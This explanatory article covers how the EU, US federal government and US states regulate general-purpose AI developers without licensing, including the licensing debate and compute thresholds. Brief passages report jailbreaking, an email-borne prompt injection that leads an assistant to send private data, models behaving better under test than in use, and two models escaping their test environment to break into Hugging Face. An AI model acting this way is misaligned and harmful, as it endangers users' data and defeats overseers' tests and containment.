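# Rules for large general-purpose AI developers that stop short of licensing

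## Why governments turned to general-purpose AI in 2023 and 2024

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents, which are programs that carry out work on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable models, and since 2023 governments have looked for ways to oversee those companies. The strictest way is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission from a public authority before acting. The European Union, the US federal government and several US states have so far chosen less strict measures. They have collected voluntary promises from developers or passed laws that require them to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, test their models or hire outside auditors. These laws are enforced by fines and other powers.

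The search for rules short of licensing began abruptly. The EU's 2021 draft AI law imposed almost no duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, but by December 2023 European negotiators had agreed on a separate set of duties for them.

### What counts as a general-purpose model, and who builds one

Developers train such a model on a vast body of text and computer code, usually starting by having it predict the next "token", a word or part of a word. The trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. Researchers also call it a foundation model because other companies can adapt it to their own purposes. The EU's AI Act has a similar legal test, which, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, requires the model to display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct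 tasks competently.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, but definitions varied in 2023. The companies behind a new industry body, announced in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, counted only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which left out everything already on the market. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and they admitted that this was too imprecise for a statute. US states later chose a numerical threshold. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

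These definitions exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out because anyone who builds one for that purpose intends or at least foresees the harm, and a more targeted law can deal with it. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, may not know what the model can do.

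Few organisations can afford to develop frontier models. The UK government (2023) listed the following participants in a testing agreement that November: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create. A summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, expected the next ones to need hundreds of millions of dollars for computing alone. It therefore expected special rules to bind only a handful of rich companies and leave other developers mostly unaffected.

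### Why the first rules missed the developer

Before 2023, European lawmakers sorted AI by what people used it for. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban some uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device, and require transparency for certain others. The Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk.

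The duties fell mainly on the provider of the finished system, much as product-safety law places them on the manufacturer. Under the 2021 text, a firm that sold a hiring tool built on another company's language model had to meet the requirements. The company that trained the model appeared only in a list of third parties, alongside suppliers of software tools and data, who should cooperate "as appropriate". According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for tasks such as classifying images, and assumed that the maker of a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

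That assumption is weaker when thousands of products use the same model, because a flaw in the model reaches all of them and each product maker is poorly placed to find it. Also, someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack is not using a high-risk product in the 2021 sense.

Slovenia, which chaired the EU member states' negotiations on the AI Act in the second half of 2021, wanted to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly. France, which chaired next, proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The member states kept that approach in the position they adopted under Czech chairmanship on 6 December 2022, but it had a large loophole, because a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

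### From ChatGPT to the AI Act

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days before that vote. By January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application until then. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No pause followed, but the letter's other proposals have remained more relevant: new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification industry, and liability for harm. In May, the heads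 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice were explicitly calling for licensing.

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that an article in this version introduced the term "foundation model" to the text. The article gave developers of these models duties regardless of how the models were eventually used. In July the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from leading American companies. The scope note in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited these to models more powerful than the frontier at the time, and the companies intended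 them to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other measures, required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

Two days later ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also wrote that the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' abilities, which makes them hard to predict. The declaration was not binding, but it mattered because governments with little else in common agreed that a model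 itself can be dangerous, even before anyone builds a product on it. Fewer governments joined the separate agreement on testing future models, and China was not among them.

By then the AI Act was in its last round of negotiation between Parliament, Commission and member states, and one of the most contested and heavily lobbied questions was whether to regulate model developers. The negotiators settled that question on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's new term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, would also have to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 with 523 votes in favour (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*).

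In May 2024 the UK government and South Korea announced safety commitments from 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, in connection with a second summit, held in Seoul. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on developers of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### The case for putting duties on the developer

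*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, gives the fullest version of the argument that moved governments that year. Its 24 contributors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies the rules would bind. Anderljung and colleagues raised this in their summary and said it was healthy for readers to suspect bias. The argument rests on three problems.

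One reason governments turned to general-purpose AI was that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can jump. Researchers had seen such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test for every task a model might be good at, and abilities keep growing after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a search engine or calculator can do more than one without them. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the sudden jumps were in dispute, and some researchers attributed them to all-or-nothing scoring of the tests. But even if an ability grows smoothly, it will surprise a developer who never measured it.

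A second problem is that it is hard to prevent the misuse of deployed models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get past the refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material. For example, an email that looks harmless to its reader may contain text that leads an AI assistant to send the reader's private data elsewhere. Harmful requests also often look like legitimate ones. A model can write copy equally well for a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and the developer cannot tell which one it is helping.

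The capabilities of these models also spread beyond their developers. Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. They can get it if the developer publishes it, someone steals it, or a rival reproduces it. Reproduction usually took one or two years at that time, but models could spread much faster. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the underlying files on several websites. A Stanford group then spent less than 600 dollars adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research found that models adapted this way do not match the abilities of the larger model they imitate.

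Each problem makes the others worse. A developer that does not know what its model can do will not build the right safeguards, and once copies of the model are circulating, it cannot recall them. Rules for hospitals or power companies do not help then, because the people most likely to do harm are criminals and hostile governments, who do not obey those industries' regulators. Because thieves can steal a model before its release, Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to begin during development.

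They proposed three building blocks:

- **Safety standards** that experts, companies and civil society write together and revise often. At the least, developers would assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, match the form of release to the risk, and reassess when new information comes in.
- **Visibility for regulators**, through disclosure, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
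- **Ways to secure compliance**, which run from voluntary certification, through a regulator with power to investigate and fine, to a licence.

They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They acknowledged that early rules could become fixed while the science was still immature, burden safety research, or entrench the largest companies, and that the industry could capture a regulator that lacked its own expertise.

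### The sceptics, and the quarrel over models and uses

Many people in the field did not accept the premise. The pause letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four replied within days that the signatories were focusing on hypothetical harms and ignoring present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They still wanted regulation, above all rules requiring companies to disclose their training data. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also said the dangers described in the letter were speculative.

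This description was fair given the evidence available in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. But they argued that the next generation might, that no one could tell in advance, and that the chance was high enough to prepare for. So the two camps disagreed less about the facts than about how much proof a government needs before it acts, given that passing a law takes years and new models can be developed within months.

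France, Germany and Italy made a different objection in November 2023, and it came close to removing binding rules on models from the AI Act. In a joint paper described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), the three governments held that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. Their position was partly industrial policy. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play in the top league. The governments mainly opposed a law that could punish developers. They still wanted developers to publish model cards, documents that explain what a model can do and where its limits lie, under "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first.

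The best reply, made in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, is that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one application, so duties on the most capable models extend the Act's risk-based approach rather than abandon it. The paper also criticizes the Act for counting a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, which may leave out a known risk from smaller models even when it grows to the same scale.

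The debate over whether to regulate models or their uses continued after the EU's AI Act. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom faulted the California bill for ignoring whether a system is deployed in a high-risk setting, which is the argument for regulating uses. In Europe, the rules for models were added last but are now enforceable, while the EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

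Later events have confirmed much of what governments worried about in 2023. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had autonomously found hundreds of software vulnerabilities in critical American systems and crafted attacks against them. Anthropic discovered this itself and restricted access, so the case is better evidence that models can be dangerous than that their dangers emerge unexpectedly. In July OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This strongly supports the view that rules must apply to a model before its release. The break-in was not wholly unforeseen, since Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a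 New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier. Capabilities have also spread faster than the one or two years expected in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model close in performance to one OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. The gravest fears, of mass-casualty weapons made with a model's help or a lasting loss of human control, remain forecasts.

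### The laws and agreements since 2023

European and American policy have diverged since 2024. The AI Act's duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, so states have acted in its place. Illinois became the third state to do so, after California and New York, when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

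President Trump has kept to voluntary measures. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders officials to design a scheme that developers may choose to join. On 29 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

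| Law or agreement | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary; Congress has passed no law to replace them |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 30 October 2023 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary; 16 companies joined at the start |
| EU AI Act | In force from 1 August 2024 | Model duties apply; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
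| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024 | Never became law; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, with amendments in 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | 2 June 2026 | In force; participation by developers is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
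| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (US) | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary; six signatories and no enforcement mechanism |

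## What a licence is, and the case for stopping short of one

No law or agreement that Europe or the United States has adopted since 2023 requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model. People use "licensing" to mean anything from registration to a government veto, and a sound argument against a veto may not apply to registration.

### The test: waiting for a yes

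A simple way to recognise a licensing rule is to ask what happens if the public authority does nothing, perhaps because it lacks staff or cannot decide. Under a licensing rule the developer has to wait for approval, whereas under any lesser measure it can go ahead.

| Measure | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name and certain facts in an official register | It can go ahead |
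| Notification | Tell the authority about a model or an event | It can go ahead |
| Testing duty | Test the model or let others test it | It can go ahead after the tests |
| Notification with a waiting period | Tell the authority, then wait a fixed time | It can go ahead when the time is up |
| Stop order | Nothing beforehand, but obey if an order comes | It can carry on |
| Licence | Apply and wait for permission | It cannot go ahead |

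Measures short of licensing can still be burdensome. Thorough testing can cost far more than a licence application, and a stop order can take a product off the market overnight. Under licensing, though, the developer has to act first, by convincing the authority. Without it, an authority that wants to halt a model already in use has to notice the problem, and may have to prove it in court.

The licence people most often have in mind is the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants for new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, which they define as a regulator requiring a firm to test its product and then using the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The testing requirement and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse has a say in how firms test, and it usually wants more evidence than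 a firm would gather for itself. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have reason to keep the trust of the officials who will judge the next one. Without the power to refuse, only a duty to test remains. Under President Biden's 2023 order, for example, developers had to report certain test results but did not need anyone's approval.

A law can also license auditors without licensing developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, the independent organisations that check developers' safety work would need a licence from a federal official before starting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would publish reports, disclose incidents and appear in a public federal registry, but they would not need approval before starting work.

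### Hard cases

China comes close to licensing, although its rules don't use the word. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, set special duties for providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes chatbots open to the public. These providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chinese administrative law distinguishes such a filing (*bei'an*) from a licence, and under the older rules on algorithms a company could file up to ten working days after launch.

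The practice for chatbots is stricter. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The regulator's provincial office examines the results and sends the file to the national office, and companies launch once the national office has accepted it. Baidu was one of the first companies to be accepted, and it opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

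A chatbot stays off the market if the regulator doesn't respond, so the filing requirement is in effect a licence, though a narrow one. A company can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as material that offends "core socialist values" or discriminates against a group, and few concern the catastrophic harms that worry Western legislators.

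The American case is the reverse, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order led to a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI had planned to open its new model GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

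The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes from this sequence that the review is voluntary in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but its chronology supports the conclusion for GPT-5.6 at least. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, yet it waited twelve days for approval, having just seen a competitor lose its products. Judged by the companies' behaviour rather than the legal text, this is licensing. A statute would normally attach published criteria and a means of appeal to a licence. Here the government has not published the framework for the review, so a developer cannot know what would win approval and has no obvious way to contest a refusal.

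A duty to notify and then wait is harder to classify. Under a 1938 American law, for example, a drug manufacturer sent the FDA its evidence of safety and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The examiner, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. The company withdrew its application after reports of severe birth defects arrived from Europe. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold.

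A waiting period is not a licence as long as the deadline binds the authority, since an overworked office can then delay a launch only for the set time. If officials can restart or extend the wait at will, as Kelsey in effect could, the developer needs their approval to launch. Anyone reading an AI bill with a waiting period should therefore look for the clause on extensions.

### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

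Licensing became a serious proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He asked for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the industry, proposed an FDA-like regime to weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Within a week OpenAI's leaders added that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should be exempt from such requirements.

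The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, included licensing in a framework for legislation that September. According to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, the licensing requirement would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would grant licences and could audit applicants. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The licence would therefore depend mainly on the company's practices, as a bank's does, whereas the FDA judges each product.

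A more demanding version would require a licence at each stage of a model's life. In Smith's (2024) example from *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need approval for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith wanted to include the early stages because another country could steal a model from a poorly secured computing cluster before any release review began.

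Congress enacted none of this, and later bills put more weight on testing. One bipartisan group of senators proposed a federal office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, as MacKenzie described in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal themselves introduced a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By May 2025, two years after asking for licences, Altman had moved further from them, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI.

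Proposals for permits returned in 2026, when Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders backed the Ban Superintelligence Act. Under the act, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department's head would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

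Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that researchers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising remedies. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which goes much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and rely on independent organisations for the testing. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

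Other federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 would let the government block dangerous models without requiring approval before every release. These include the draft reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Legislators have thus been quicker to accept government intervention against a particular model than to accept licensing.

### Can a regulator recognise a safe model?

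The case for stopping short of a licence begins with a gap in what regulators know. An authority that must approve or reject a product has to know what to look for, and drug regulators mostly do. They know that many medicines strain the liver, for instance, and they have standard measurements for liver damage and trials large enough to estimate how often it occurs. The trial results also carry over to pharmacies, because the molecule sold there is the same one that was tested.

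Frontier AI meets few of these conditions, as Carpenter and Ezell show. Catastrophic risk has no established indicators, and nobody can assign a probability to some harms or even describe them in advance. In red-teaming, the main method of testing, people attack a model to expose its flaws, but they tend to look for what they can already imagine. Banks and their supervisors had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when none of their stress tests included a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

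A licensing scheme also has to specify which changes to a model need a new approval. Developers and their customers keep changing a model after its release, and the changes can make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but if no change needs approval, the model in use will soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

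Smith accepted that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and still favoured licensing. One reason to agree is that without licensing, the developer decides whether to release a model. If the regulator cannot tell whether the model is safe, the developer probably cannot either, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. A licence can also depend on things an inspector can verify today, rather than on proof that a model is safe. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, officials would check whether a company has testing and incident-reporting programmes, and Smith's version would add security against theft.

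The history of medicine also suggests that a regulator's power to refuse approval helps produce the knowledge needed to use it. The FDA's standards for reviewing drugs developed together with the methods of clinical trials, and companies ran better trials partly because the agency could reject their drugs. The gap in knowledge is therefore a strong argument against asking a regulator to guarantee that a model is harmless, but a much weaker one against licensing companies on the basis of their security and testing.

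### Incumbents, capture and political favour

Licensing raises the cost of entering a market, especially for start-ups, which usually lack the lawyers and compliance staff that large companies have. Even Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a handful of companies. For this reason, many people were suspicious of Altman's request for licences in 2023, when OpenAI was the market leader. A related worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Most experts in machine learning work in companies and universities, so a new agency would have to learn much of its job from the companies applying for licences.

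A high threshold partly addresses this, because a newcomer that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a licence application. Carpenter and Ezell note that the rising cost of training already favours a few dominant firms. They suspect that approval regulation may depend on such concentration, because a regulator can keep track of a small number of companies. But they add that more efficient training methods could let many smaller organisations build capable models. A fixed threshold based on training compute would then miss some dangerous models, and a lower one would burden the newcomers that the high threshold was meant to spare.

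Capture is also a danger under lighter rules. When the law requires companies to write their own safety frameworks, they control the content of the rules from the start. A coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this complaint in a September letter to the Senate, demanding that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

The events of 2026 added a danger largely overlooked in the debate of 2023, that a president might use control over model releases for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while passing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but nothing in an unpublished framework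 would expose them. The centre still wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It objects to secret and unlimited discretion, which a licensing statute could reduce. Such a statute would still leave officials with more power over individual companies than a rule that lets a company release a model unless the government objects.

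### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

A regulator can refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Wrongful refusals are damaging in a field where a model may be out of date within months, and officials have a motive to refuse too often. They are likely to be blamed if a product they approved causes a disaster, but few people notice the benefits of a product that never appeared. Foreign developers do not have to wait for approval. Carpenter and Ezell expect places with looser rules to attract laboratories and data centres, and a model built there could do harm anywhere. They conclude that national approval rules would have limited effect unless countries coordinated.

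However, rules that stop short of a licence may save less time than they appear to. In drug regulation, most of the cost of approval comes from the trials that precede the decision. A law that requires the same tests but gives the regulator no veto imposes most of the same cost. The developer avoids the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal.

Whether that saving is worth the danger depends on how much harm a later order could still prevent. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can switch off public access quickly, as happened with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, which limits the damage from a mistaken release to what occurs in the meantime. An order cannot recall a model once someone has published or stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nor can it undo an epidemic. Carpenter and Ezell, who otherwise recommend learning step by step, concede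 that the worst harms might create conditions that are hard to escape and may call for stricter rules from the outset. By this reasoning, requiring prior permission is easiest to defend for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and hardest for an ordinary update to a hosted chatbot.

The stage at which a licence is required matters just as much. A licence for release, which the MONITOR Act would require, would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the two OpenAI models were still being tested. Smith's licence for training, or a permit for internal use, might have stopped it if the regulator had set the right conditions for containing a model during tests.

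Supporters of licensing also argue that the rush to release models is part of the danger. If each developer decides for itself when a model is ready, a careful one loses ground to a careless one and is tempted to weaken its safety promises. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A licence would remove that temptation for all companies in a country. But any binding safety standard with serious penalties would do the same, so competitive pressure is a better argument against voluntary promises than against all rules short of a licence.

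### Learning from lighter rules

Some who doubt that licensing would work today see lighter rules as preparation for it. A government that runs a register or a reporting scheme has to define which models count, find informative tests and catch companies that do not comply, all of which a licensing authority would also need to do. Carpenter and Ezell find precedent for this sequence in the history of drug regulation. From 1906 the US government could inspect drugs already on the market and remove them, but it could not review most drugs before sale until the 1930s, and it did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. Looser rules abroad did not lower standards either. European regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but they later moved towards the American approach.

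However, drug regulation took most of a century to mature, and crises drove some of its largest steps. Governments may not have decades to learn about AI, and waiting for the first catastrophe is hard to defend if that catastrophe could be irreversible.

A regulator can also gather knowledge that it has no power to act on. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 31 percent of those promises. They had every reason to please a strong regulator, but they already had the approval they wanted. Developers who never needed approval would have even less reason to finish such studies quickly.

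*Congress moves at tech pace*, an early commentary on the FRONTIER Act, raised a similar concern about the original bill. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and disclose who owns them, but the government could act only on large events. The coalition that wrote to the Senate argued that transparency will "continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding standards. Both concerns can be addressed without a licence, because enforceable standards and a power to stop dangerous models would also let a government act on what it learns, without making every developer wait for permission.

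American states have so far passed only lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Their passage shows what legislatures will accept, but not whether the rules work. Because these laws copy existing practice, governments can also learn little from them about how companies would respond to stricter ones.

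*Frontier AI Regulation* was cautious about licensing, but its lead author, Markus Anderljung, has since come to believe that something like it will be needed. Carpenter and Ezell are more guarded. They think the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but that better tests, closer oversight and experience with other rules could create them.

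## Which developers the rules cover

Legislators use three main criteria to decide which developers a law covers: the computing used to train a model, the size of the company, and what the model can do. The EU relies mostly on training compute, while the US states combine compute with revenue. Binding laws rely less on capability, although the voluntary federal scheme under Executive Order 14409 uses a classified capability threshold.

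### The thresholds

The lighter duties in the EU's AI Act, mainly documentation, apply to nearly all general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

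Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users.

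California, New York and Illinois define coverage by the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by showing that its model is harmless. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of California's duties apply only to large developers.

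The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. That order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a specialised model may become dangerous with far less computing. The state laws have no equivalent threshold, and they don't cover biological design tools, however much computing was used to train them, because they exclude narrow models.

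| Law | Training compute | Company size or cost | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | More than 10^25 operations (rebuttable) | None | European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | In California, the legislature |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | US Commerce Department |
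| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency |

### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a standard language model by multiplying three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

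Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26, so the model would fall under the EU's heavier duties but outside all three state laws. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would bring the operation count to only 9.6 × 10^25.

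Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek used V3 as the base for the model that came close to OpenAI's in January 2025.

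After this initial stage, the developer may fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, another form of further training, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. The computing used in both counts towards the threshold. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU also counts the computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

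Reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing, because the model has to produce its attempts before it can learn from them. If generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, the 200-billion-parameter model would pass 10^26 operations after roughly 48 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, which would take more than three times the computing of its initial training. An updated version can therefore cross the threshold at the same size, even though the original did not.

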